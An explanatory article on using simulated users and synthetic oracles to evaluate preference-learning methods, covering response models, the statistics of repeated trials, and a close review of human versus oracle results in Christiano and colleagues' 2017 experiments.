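# Simulated users in interactive preference learning: repeated trials, synthetic oracles and real people

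## How an experiment with simulated users works

Interactive preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn what a person wants by asking them questions. The person usually compares two options, such as two dinner suggestions or two short videos of a robot trying to walk. Researchers use these methods when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula that rewards it. People answer slowly and expect payment, so many studies test new methods on simulated users, which are programs that answer in a person's place. These studies report an average over many runs.

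### The learning loop

Someone types "What should I cook for dinner tonight?" into a chatbot. A cook who loves chilli and a cook who hates it need different replies, and the question gives no hint of which one is asking. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, built a system called UserAlign for this situation. A language model first writes 20 candidate replies, among them a creamy chicken pasta, a ribeye steak and a Thai green curry. Then the loop begins:

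1. The system picks a question. It pairs the dish that looks best so far with the dish that could still, given the answers to date, turn out better by the widest margin.
2. The user answers by choosing one of the two.
3. The system updates its estimate of the user's preferences.
4. The system acts, by returning its best dish, or goes back to step 1. It stops once no rival could beat the current favourite by more than a threshold the designer has set.

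In the simplest version of the task, the user's preferences are two weights, one for spiciness and one for plant-based food. Each dish has a position on the same two scales, and its value to the user is the sum of each position times its weight. A simulated user might have a weight of 1.8 for spice and 2.4 for plants. A curry at 0.5 on both scales is then worth 1.8 × 0.5 + 2.4 × 0.5 = 2.1, and a steak at 0 for spice and −0.5 for plants is worth −1.2. When this user picks the curry, the system discards every pair of weights under which the steak would have been worth more. A few well-chosen questions leave only a narrow range of weights. This elimination is safe only if the user never makes a mistake. If no pair of weights fits all the answers, UserAlign uses the pair that fits them best.

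The same loop can train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to get a high score, or reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which an agent acts in a game or a physics simulator, a person compares clips of its behaviour one or two seconds long, and a neural network learns to predict a reward that would explain the person's choices. The agent trains on the predicted reward, and the next clips come from its new behaviour. Unlike the dinner system, which searches a fixed list, this one changes its supply of questions as it learns, so a wrong estimate early on also affects what the person sees later.

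### Putting a program in the person's place

To run the loop without a person, the experimenter fixes a ground-truth reward, a rule that gives every option a number. In the two-scale dinner task, the rule is a pair of weights, which Pădurean and colleagues drew at random. In a video game, it can be the game's score. The simulated user uses the rule to compare the two options and answers accordingly, and at the end the experimenter grades the learner against the same rule. Christiano and colleagues used the simplest form, a synthetic oracle that immediately picks whichever clip earned more reward, or answers "equal" when both earned the same.

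The learner must never see the rule itself. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), for example, a hidden reward generates the comparisons, and the agent receives only these, both in training and in use. Information about the rule can also leak in subtle ways. Christiano and colleagues altered their robot tasks slightly because the environments encoded information about the goal.

The same rule produces the answers and marks the result, so a perfect grade means that the learner recovered a preference the experimenter had written into the rule. That preference was fixed from the start and gave every option a number. A real cook may have no such preference, and may form one while reading the options. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) points out that a simulated user also needs an existing solution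 to draw on, so it can only test a method on problems that somebody has already solved. This excludes unsolved problems, where the methods are most useful.

### From reward to answer

An oracle that is always right is a poor likeness of a person, and most researchers who want a noisier user reach for the Bradley–Terry model. It is a response model, a rule that turns hidden preferences into the probability of each answer. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, write it with a rationality constant β, which sets how reliably the user picks the better option. Leaving out a term they add for forgetful users, the chance of preferring clip A to clip B is

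P(A over B) = e^(β·R_A) / (e^(β·R_A) + e^(β·R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two clips. Suppose A is worth 5 and B is worth 4. With β = 0 the exponent vanishes and the probability is 1/2, a coin toss. With β = 1 it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. With β = 5 it is 0.993, and as β grows without limit the user becomes the exact oracle. To produce an answer at β = 1, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses A if the number falls below 0.73.

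The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so clips worth 105 and 104 give the same 0.73. The learner uses the formula in reverse, looking for the reward that makes the observed answers most probable. If A wins 73 comparisons out of 100, the best estimate of the gap is ln(73/27), or 0.99, close to the true gap of 1. A perfect oracle would choose A all 100 times, so without noise this pair alone would show which clip is better but not by how much.

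β multiplies the reward, which means that a value of β says little until one knows the scale of the reward. *MAVRL* (2026), a study of learning from several types of feedback, sets β at 5, which sounds almost deterministic, but applies it to the average reward per step. For two clips of 32 steps with totals of 5 and 4, the averages differ by 1/32 and the better clip wins only 54% of the time.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a mistake falls to zero as the gap in reward grows, but a tired or distracted person will sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore built into their learner the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the probability of a correct answer at 95%. Lee and colleagues gave their simulated teachers several more failings of this kind.

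The simulated user and the learner may also share a response model. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which ran simulations alongside experiments with people, used 50 synthetic participants with hidden weights. They chose by the Bradley–Terry rule with β = 2, the same model that underlies the paper's inference procedure. Using a matched model is a good check that an estimator works when its assumptions hold, but it cannot test the assumptions themselves.

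### What can be measured

The usual measure of a trained agent is normalised return. Lee and colleagues define it as the average reward the agent earns after learning from preferences, divided by the average reward of an agent trained directly on the ground truth. If the first agent earns 800 points and the second earns 1,000, the normalised return is 0.8.

A learner can also be graded on the reward function it has inferred. Subtracting one reward function from the other is a poor comparison, because doubling every reward creates a difference without changing behaviour. The most common remedy is the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) outlines. To compute it, researchers convert both reward functions to a standard form that removes differences with no effect on which behaviour is best, rescale them to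 the same size, and measure the distance between them over a chosen set of situations. The result depends on which situations are chosen. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains reward models that work from images, gathers half of its 2,000 test observations from random behaviour and half from an agent trained on the true reward, so that neither random nor expert behaviour dominates the comparison.

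Neither measure is available for a real person's preferences, because nobody has access to the reward function in that person's head, if there is one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls direct evaluation impossible in that case. Researchers can still train an agent on the learned reward and ask people whether they like the result. The paper warns that human approval then serves as both training signal and test, so a flaw in people's judgement can affect the training and go unnoticed in the test.

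Researchers can train an agent on real people's answers and still compute a normalised return if the task has a score. The return then measures success by that score, which may not be what the people wanted. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that earned almost the same reward. When an agent trained on such ratings scores badly, it may have failed to learn the participants' preferences, or it may have learned preferences that the score doesn't measure.

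Label agreement is the share of questions on which a simulated user and a person give the same answer, and measuring it doesn't require a hidden reward. But even a perfect simulator often scores below 100%. Suppose two users have identical preferences and both choose between the clips worth 5 and 4 with β = 1. They both pick A or both pick B with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. Agreement of 61% could therefore come from a perfect simulator if the questions are close calls, but it would indicate a very bad one if they are easy.

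### Why researchers simulate

Besides providing a known right answer, simulated users save human time. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds for an average question, and their work on an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours. Repeating a five-hour experiment ten times with the same settings would take 50 hours, more than a working week. Experiments with language models can require much more human time. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) trains on 200,000 prompts with simulated choices. At one comparison per prompt and one minute per comparison, people would have needed over 3,300 hours.

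People also change as they take part, learning how the system behaves and getting tired or bored. Balog and Zhai (2024) note in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that even the same person would not act the same way in a second run, which makes it hard to compare today's system with one built next year. A simulated user can start afresh each time. It also gives the experimenter control. Bignold and colleagues, for example, set how often an adviser is right and how often it is available, and observe how each affects learning.

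Bignold and colleagues count the variability of human participants among the problems that simulation solves. Removing that variability is fair when comparing two algorithms, but a finished product will encounter it, and a test without it can't measure how well the product handles it. They recommend simulated users for early development and indicative results, and say that simulated users do not replace people.

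### Kinds of simulated user

An exact oracle always picks the option with the higher ground-truth reward. Exact oracles are still used. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, for example, uses one in its benchmark of human labelling efficiency, so the benchmark doesn't account for human error. A noisy rule, usually Bradley–Terry, adds random errors whose size the experimenter chooses.

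Other simulators base their behaviour on records of real people. The one in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* is a large reward model, trained on human feedback, that scores two replies and then picks one at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry rule. The paper argues that results are more likely to carry over to real people because this model is far bigger than the ones under test, so its choices are more complex than they can represent, as human choices may be. This is plausible, though a large model's choices may be complex in different ways from a person's. Researchers can also use records to check a simulator directly. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares simulated replies with what real chatbot users wrote next, at 9,484 points in 4,000 conversations kept out of training.

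The newest kind of simulated user is a general-purpose language model given a description of a person to imitate. Pădurean and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini short invented personas, including one with a plant-based diet who avoids all spicy food. *PRISM-X* (2026) instead gave GPT-4o the profiles of real participants, including their own accounts of their values, and ran the simulation as a counterpart to a human study.

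Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, describe the trade-offs between these kinds of simulated user. Explicit rules are easy to interpret and adjust but rigid, models fitted to logs predict well but are opaque, and language models can handle open-ended conversation but make up behaviour and are hard to keep within human limits. Moving from rules to language models also makes it harder to check the learner's result against a known right answer. A Bradley–Terry user has weights that the experimenter can compare with the learner's estimate, but a persona in a prompt has no such weights, so the experimenter has to use the same language model to judge the final result.

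Pădurean and colleagues did this for food questions and then recruited people for the same kind of task. They measured the win rate, the share of cases in which the user prefers the system's final reply to the chatbot's default one. With simulated personas, a reply picked at random won 54% of the time, and UserAlign's choice won 100% after about eleven questions. With people playing a persona, the random reply won 44% and UserAlign's choice 89% after ten questions. Both win rates were about ten points lower with people, so the gain over a random reply was almost the same, 45 points compared with 46. When people followed their own tastes, the gain was 42 points. All these win rates except the perfect score have a standard error of roughly three or four points, so the close match is partly luck. Still, someone who had seen only the simulated results would have chosen the right method, but would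 have expected people to prefer its replies more often than they did.

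## What averaging over repeated trials can and cannot remove

Averaging over repeated trials reduces chance error but not simulator bias, the difference between results with simulated users and results with real ones. Thousands more invented personas would have made UserAlign's simulated win rate more precise, but would not have closed the ten-point gap between that rate and the result with people. Averaging also reduces only the chance error that comes from things the experimenter varies between trials.

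### What changes between trials

A trial is one complete run of the learning loop, with one simulated user and one seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each agent it produces to one animal. Two agents from the same algorithm start with different random numbers in their neural networks and then have different experiences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists smaller causes of variation, such as the order in which an agent replays its memories and irregularities in how graphics processors compute. These irregularities can make two runs differ even when they share a seed.

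A simulated user adds two more sources of variation, the noise in its answers and the preferences the experimenter gives it. The sources that varied across trials determine which future cases the average describes.

| What changes between trials | What the average describes |
|---|---|
| The learner's seed | New runs of the same learner on the same task with the same user |
| The environment, such as starting positions or the list of dishes | New instances of the same kind of task |
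| The noise in the answers | The same user answering on another occasion |
| The simulated user's preferences | New users from the same made-up population |

The table has no row for the response model because most experiments use the same one throughout. If every simulated user follows the Bradley–Terry rule with β = 1, the average describes people who answer that way, however many users are simulated.

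*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) reports a typical experiment of this kind. TAMER is a method in which a trainer watches an agent and marks its actions as good or bad. Karalus and Lindner let the trainer add remarks such as "turning left would have been better here", and found that agents learned faster with them. The trainer was a synthetic oracle, an agent that had already learned the task. The experiment used 25 seeds, which varied the learner and the environment, but only one oracle per task. The averages therefore describe new learners taught by the same oracle. They cannot show how much the benefit varies from one teacher to another, however many seeds are used.

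Some researchers have suggested that everyone use the same fixed seeds so that others can reproduce the results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reply that this does not show whether an algorithm works with other seeds, and that a particular set of seeds may favour one algorithm over another.

### Bias and variance

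Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a learner succeeds with real people, and estimates this by averaging n independent simulated trials. The expected squared distance between the estimate and the truth is

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

The bias is the learner's true success rate with simulated users minus its true success rate with people. The variance measures how widely single trials scatter around their average. Averaging over n trials divides the variance by n but does not change the bias.

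Take a learner that asks a user five times which of two options is better and goes with the majority. The simulated user gives the right answer 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. The majority is right if at least three answers are, which happens with probability

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

If real people give the right answer only 75% of the time, the same calculation yields a success rate of 0.896, so the simulation overestimates it by 9.5 percentage points. Increasing the number of simulated trials from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the simulated success rate from 0.9 points to 0.09, but leaves the 9.5-point gap unchanged. The root mean squared error of the simulated rate as an estimate for real people therefore falls only from 9.54 points to 9.50.

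Trials with real people have no simulator bias. In this example, averaging just eleven trials, each with a different person, gives a typical error of 9.2 points, which is large but still smaller than the error from averaging any number of simulated trials.

A person who is right 75% of the time is noisier than the simulated user, but the learner can compensate by repeating the question. With 25 answers, the majority is right 99.7% of the time. But people can also be wrong systematically. Suppose the camera angle makes a robot's fall look like a jump, and a person is right only 40% of the time on clips of that kind. Repeating the question then makes the result worse, because the learner accumulates evidence for the wrong option. The majority is right 32% of the time with five answers, 15% with 25, and 2% with 101.

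Matching the simulated user's average accuracy to people's doesn't solve this. Suppose that people are right 90% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average accuracy of 75%. If the simulated user is 75% accurate on every question, its success rate will rise from 89.6% with five answers to 99.7% with 25, while the real rate will fall from 79% to 75%.

Karalus and Lindner tried to make their oracle more realistic by having it give feedback less often and mixing in random feedback. Their method still beat the original TAMER when the extra remark named a better action, but it had difficulty matching TAMER under less reliable feedback when the remark named a situation in which the action would have been right. They believe these conditions are realistic enough for the results to hold in practice, but say that definite results need human trainers. Their caution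 is justified, because random feedback imitates a careless teacher and is a poor guide to the effect of one who consistently misunderstands the task.

Experimenters often care less about the success rate than about which of two methods is better. A bias that affects both methods equally cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, as it roughly did for UserAlign's gain over a random reply. But a bias may not affect both methods equally. In the majority example, asking five times instead of once raises success by 9.1 points with the simulated user and by 14.6 points with a person who is right 75% of the time. With a person who is right 40% of the time, it lowers success by 8.3 points.

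Bias also has sources unrelated to users. Some researchers report the best score an agent reached during training, and others report the score at the end. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice changed scores by more than the real gap between methods on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which agents get two to three hours of play per game. The algorithm CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, DER far exceeded CURL's published result.

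Patterson and colleagues also describe a researcher who tries many settings of an algorithm with ten runs each, picks the winner, and then runs it a hundred times. The hundred runs measure the performance of the chosen settings precisely, but with only ten runs to compare them, the researcher may well have picked the wrong settings, so the result may not be the algorithm's best performance. The user model is another such choice, and results can change when a different language model plays the users.

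### More users or more repeats

Dividing the variance by n is correct only if the trials are independent, and repeated trials with the same simulated user are not. If a user has unusual tastes that the learner handles badly, all of that user's trials will tend to go badly. Let σ_u be the standard deviation of the users' own long-run scores, and σ_e the standard deviation from one trial to the next with the same user. With U users and R repeats each,

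variance of the mean = σ_u² / U + σ_e² / (U × R)

For scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with σ_u = 0.10 and σ_e = 0.20, running five users 100 times each gives a variance of 0.01/5 + 0.04/500 = 0.00208 and a standard error of 0.046. Using the same 500 trials to run 100 users five times each gives a standard error of 0.013. With five users, even an infinite number of repeats would only reduce the standard error to 0.045, because repeats do not reduce the first term, 0.01/5.

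A careless calculation can hide the difference. If the experimenter treats the 500 trials of the five-user design as independent, the standard error is 0.010 and the error bar extends about 0.02 either side of the average. The right calculation first averages each user's 100 trials, then computes the error bar from the five averages, which gives about 0.13 either side.

The same issue arises when researchers test language models, with questions in place of users. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that if the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, having the model answer each one twice cuts the variance of its average score by a third. Four answers per question cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the correlation between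 scores on questions about the same passage raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises evaluations that report only the variation between runs on the same questions, because different questions might change the result. But in a very large set of comparisons where both language models answered the same questions, Wang usually found more noise from random variation between repeats than from the choice of questions. For two models trained from the same starting point, the choice of questions caused only about a sixth as much error on a coding test as random variation in the answers, so repeats are very useful in that situation.

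Simulated users could resemble either case, and the only way to find out which is to run some of them more than once. Under the formula, new users are always better than repeats for a fixed number of trials. Repeats make sense when new users are hard to get, for example because each simulated user copies the profile of a real person. They are also enough if the experimenter only wants to know about those particular users.

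Trials can also be nested inside training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, tests its models on 200 questions but treats the training seed as the unit of analysis, because asking one model 200 questions is not equivalent to testing 200 separately trained models. Similarly, Karalus and Lindner tested each agent in ten copies of the environment at regular intervals and averaged the ten results into one score, so they had 25 observations rather than 250.

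### Giving both methods the same users

When an experimenter compares two methods, some of the chance error comes from which users each method is tested on. One method may be tested on users with simple tastes and the other on users with complicated ones. To reduce this error, the experimenter can run a paired comparison, testing both methods on the same simulated users with the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. A difficult user then lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels in the subtraction.

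How much this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the two methods' scores. If both have standard deviation σ, then over n pairs

variance of the difference = 2σ² (1 − ρ) / n

Without pairing, the factor (1 − ρ) is missing. Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 0.05 when scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The necessary number of trials per method is

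n = 2 × 0.2² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 250

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With a correlation of 0.8, about 50 pairs are enough. That is 100 runs in total, compared with 500.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured such correlations in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a government learns a tax policy with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one set of runs, the basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052. When Sharma treated the same runs as unpaired, the interval ran from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, so it wasn't clear that inequality had fallen.

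Sharma used a single simulator, and the correlation may not be high elsewhere. If it is zero, pairing makes no difference. If it is negative, meaning that users who suit one method tend to suit the other poorly, pairing increases the error.

Two methods given the same seed may also encounter different random events. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with networks of different sizes. Initializing the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two runs are at different points in the random sequence when the program chooses a starting position, and the agents begin in different places. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random-number generators for the agent and the environment. By the same reasoning, a simulated user needs its own generator, or two learners that share a seed may meet users with different tastes.

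Pairing is one advantage of simulation, because researchers can test two methods on the same simulated user without the first affecting how the user responds to the second.

### How many trials are enough

Between three and ten runs per task is usual in reinforcement learning, according to Agarwal and colleagues, because training is expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows how badly this can mislead. In one experiment, the same algorithm learned to make a simulated animal run, ten times over with the same settings and different seeds. The ten runs were then split into two groups of five, whose average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. A statistical test agreed, with a p-value of 0.0016. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real one.)

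Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, got a similar result when they compared five runs with five others (p = 0.031). They then measured how often such mistakes happen by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and testing them for a difference. With groups of five and a 5% threshold, false alarms should occur 5% of the time. They occurred about 10% of the time with the bootstrap, a method explained below, and somewhat more than 5% with a standard t-test.

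The number of runs needed to detect a difference between methods rises with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models by reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.05. With that much noise, detecting an improvement of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per method. Detecting three points takes 44 seeds, and detecting two takes about 99. Many published improvements are no larger than two points.

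The formula requires an advance estimate of the standard deviation, which usually comes from a small pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds for the pilot, and Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20. Small pilots tend to underestimate the standard deviation. In one of Colas and colleagues' examples, the experiment needs 17 runs per method, but an unlucky pilot of five runs would lead to an estimate of only seven.

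*CRAX* (2026), a set of fast simulated environments, illustrates the problem with real training runs. Averaged over eight tasks, the 95% interval shrank from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, though, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. When simulated users take little compute to run, a pilot of 20 runs is the better choice.

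Testing many methods requires even more runs. With five independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Patterson and colleagues describe the simplest correction, dividing the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, and point out that the stricter threshold requires more runs.

### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

The usual way to report chance error is a 95% confidence interval. If someone repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. When the scores follow a bell curve, the interval is

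average ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is a multiplier that allows for the uncertainty in s. Patterson and colleagues give its value as 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number grows.

The true average here is the average over infinitely many simulated trials. In the majority example, 10,000 trials give an interval from 99.0% to 99.3%. That interval is correct for the simulated user, but it does not account for the difference between the simulated user and real people, whose success rate was 89.6%.

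A confidence interval also gives little idea of how much individual results differ, because it narrows towards a point as trials accumulate. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend tolerance intervals as well, which cover a stated share of individual agents, such as 90%. More runs make a tolerance interval more accurate but don't shrink it to a point. When most of the variation comes from differences between users, a tolerance interval gives a designer a better idea of how well or badly the system will work for most people.

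If the scores don't follow a bell curve, researchers often use the bootstrap. From n scores, a program draws n at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some scores appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the average of this new sample and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval.

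When each user has several trials, the bootstrap must resample whole users, keeping each user's trials together, or it will wrongly treat the 500 trials as independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for language-model tests, similarly accounts for repeated answers to the same question. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) combines the bootstrap with pairing. It runs each variant of its method on the same 50 seeds and resamples those seeds 50,000 times.

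The bootstrap resamples completed runs, so it can't account for kinds of failure that don't appear in them. Patterson and colleagues trained an agent on a task in which about 5% of runs failed badly. Ten runs will include no such failure about 60% of the time, and their bootstrap interval will then be narrow and too optimistic. On this task, it took about 20 runs to obtain accurate intervals and 30 to estimate the average well. When every run succeeds, the bootstrap interval for the success rate has zero width. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses another kind of interval for success rates, which runs from 92.9% to 100% when all 50 seeds succeed, so that result is still compatible with a failure rate of 7%.

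Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, while Agarwal and colleagues found that it worked well with ten runs per game. These results are consistent because Agarwal and colleagues resampled the runs of each of 26 games separately and then combined them, which gave them 260 scores. With three runs per game, their intervals were also too narrow. An experiment on a single task has no scores from other tasks to combine, so the 20-run minimum should apply.

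A single run gives no estimate of chance error, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed an anecdote. This matters for experiments with people because they are expensive to repeat. In their Atari experiments, for example, Christiano and colleagues compared averaged runs with an oracle to single runs with human feedback.

### Averages that leave out the extremes

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the ordinary mean with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores left after discarding the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. They designed it for collections of games. A few games with enormous scores can dominate the mean, and an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median. The interquartile mean avoids both problems and needs fewer runs. On Atari 100k, reliable conclusions from medians took 50 to 100 runs per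 game, more than most research groups can manage.

Within a single task, the same trimming can hide failures. Patterson and colleagues found rare but catastrophic failures in nearly every environment where they tested a popular algorithm. In a simulated moon landing, some agents flew away. Dropping those runs makes the result smoother but ignores a real defect. In *SUN* (2026), a study of how agents seek out new situations, one variant ranked second by the interquartile mean and fifth by the median, because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. *SUN* counts this in favour of the interquartile mean, which describes typical performance. That is reasonable for a researcher who can discard a failed agent and train another, but less so when each run represents a system that somebody will use.

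Trimming across users is worse, because the lowest quarter of the scores may belong to the same people every time. For example, a dinner recommender tested on 20 simulated users might score 0.9 with 15 of them and 0.2 with the other five, who have unusual tastes, for a mean of 0.725. The interquartile mean leaves out the five lowest scores, which all belong to the badly served users, and five of the highest, so it is 0.9. A second recommender that scores 0.85 with everybody has a higher mean but a lower interquartile mean, so ranking by the interquartile mean would put the system that fails a quarter of its users first. An experimenter who reports the ordinary mean over users, together with the average score of the worst-served tenth, would choose the second recommender.

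## Atari and robot control: an oracle that knows the reward

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors compared examples of the agent's behavior in some runs, and a synthetic oracle did so in others. The researchers wanted to show that human comparisons could train an agent on tasks this complex, and they used the oracle as a baseline. Because the learning algorithm was the same in both cases, the results also show how well runs with an oracle predict runs with people.

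### How the contractors and the oracle answered

The learner trained three neural networks to predict the reward, each on its own bootstrap sample of the answers so far. To choose its questions, it collected ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept the pairs on which the three predictions differed most. For example, it would favor a pair where the networks' estimates of the chance that clip A wins were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 over a pair where all three estimates were 0.9. The agent trained on the average of the three predicted rewards.

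A contractor could pick either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The program discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Contractors also had written instructions. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. Before labelling an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They were then told, for example, that shooting enemy ships is good and getting shot is very bad.

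These instructions roughly restate each task's reward in words, so the contractors were applying a goal the researchers gave them. The experiment tests how well people can apply such a goal to clips of a second or two. It is weaker evidence about people who answer from their own preferences.

Christiano and colleagues also dropped a penalty for large torques (twisting forces in the joints) from the robots' rewards, because human judges can't see torque in a video. This made the comparison fairer, but it also removed one reason a person's answers would normally differ from the reward.

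### One human run against an average of several

Each human result in the paper comes from a single run. The oracle results are averages of five runs per task in robotics and three in Atari. Suppose that scores vary from run to run with standard deviation s, whether people or the oracle do the labelling. The difference between one human run and the average of n oracle runs then has a standard error of

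s × √(1 + 1/n)

which is 1.10s with five oracle runs and 1.15s with three. The 1 under the root comes from the human run, so even an unlimited number of oracle runs would only bring the error down to s. The estimate of s also has to come from the same few oracle runs. For a t-test at the usual 5% level, the gap between the human and oracle results must therefore be about 3s in robotics and 5s in Atari. With three human runs per game, a gap of 2.3s would have been enough in Atari.

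The real thresholds are probably higher, because human runs also vary in who does the labelling and when. On Hopper, the human-taught agent improved unevenly because one contractor did not follow the usual schedule. On two other robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers did the labelling because time was short.

A difference between people and the oracle on any one task could easily be due to chance unless it is very large. The overall pattern is more reliable, because 15 human runs are unlikely to be all lucky or all unlucky.

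Each task had only one human run, possibly because more would have been hard to staff. A run took about a day, and contractors had to label while the agent trained. Money alone doesn't explain it. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels (answered comparisons) cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At those rates, two more human runs on each of the seven games would have cost about $900.

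### Results with simulated robots

With 700 oracle labels, agents trained on the learned reward nearly matched agents trained directly on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned reward is easier to learn from, since it gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward and so guides the agent earlier.

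Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task. At the low end, 700 human labels trained an agent about as well as 350 oracle labels. These estimates are rough because they compare one human run with oracle runs at only three sizes (350, 700 and 1,400 labels).

The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where the human-taught agent did much better than the oracle-taught ones. Contractors had instructions to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, and to consider its speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. This is reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that has learned to stand can learn to walk more easily. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

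The contractors and the oracle therefore applied different rules on Ant. An oracle programmed to prioritise standing upright might have matched or beaten the contractors. Christiano and colleagues did not report such a run, so the result is better evidence that the rule in the instructions helped than that human judgement did.

### Results on Atari

In the Atari experiments, contractors gave 5,500 labels per game. The paper says the oracle gave 350, 700 or 1,400, but these figures were almost certainly copied from the robotics experiments by mistake. A few sentences later, the paper describes results with 3,300 oracle labels. It also says that human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels, and 40% fewer than 5,500 is 3,300. A later paper by some of the same researchers also lists scores for 3,300 and 5,500 labels. The mistake matters because the printed figures would make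 it seem that people need at least about four times as many labels as the oracle.

On most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of oracle labels, or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the worse results: contractors made mistakes, different contractors labelling the same run disagreed, and labels arrived at an uneven rate, so that too many covered similar situations. The uneven rate has nothing to do with human judgement. An oracle that answered on a contractor's timetable would be easy to build and would have the same problem.

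In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the human-taught agent never got past the first level. This may be because short clips of the game can be confusing, but with only one run, it may also have been bad luck.

In Enduro, a racing game, the human-taught agent beat an agent trained on the true score with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm at the time. A3C starts by acting more or less at random, and random driving rarely overtakes another car. The contractors made up for this weakness because they tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. This was reward shaping again, although this time the instructions did not ask for it. The human-taught agent did about as well as one trained on the true score with DQN, another standard algorithm, which did not share A3C's weakness.

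Christiano and colleagues also used human labels for goals that had no score. They taught Hopper to do backflips in under an hour, using about 900 labels. They provided the labels themselves and judged the result by watching it.

### Design choices tested only on the oracle

Christiano and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing them one at a time, using only oracle labels. In one test they chose questions at random instead of searching for clips on which the networks disagreed, and on some tasks the agents did better with the random questions. This leaves open whether the search helps when people answer. Every question is equally easy for the oracle, but the clips on which the networks disagree most may also confuse people. If so, the search would make answering harder for people but not for the oracle.

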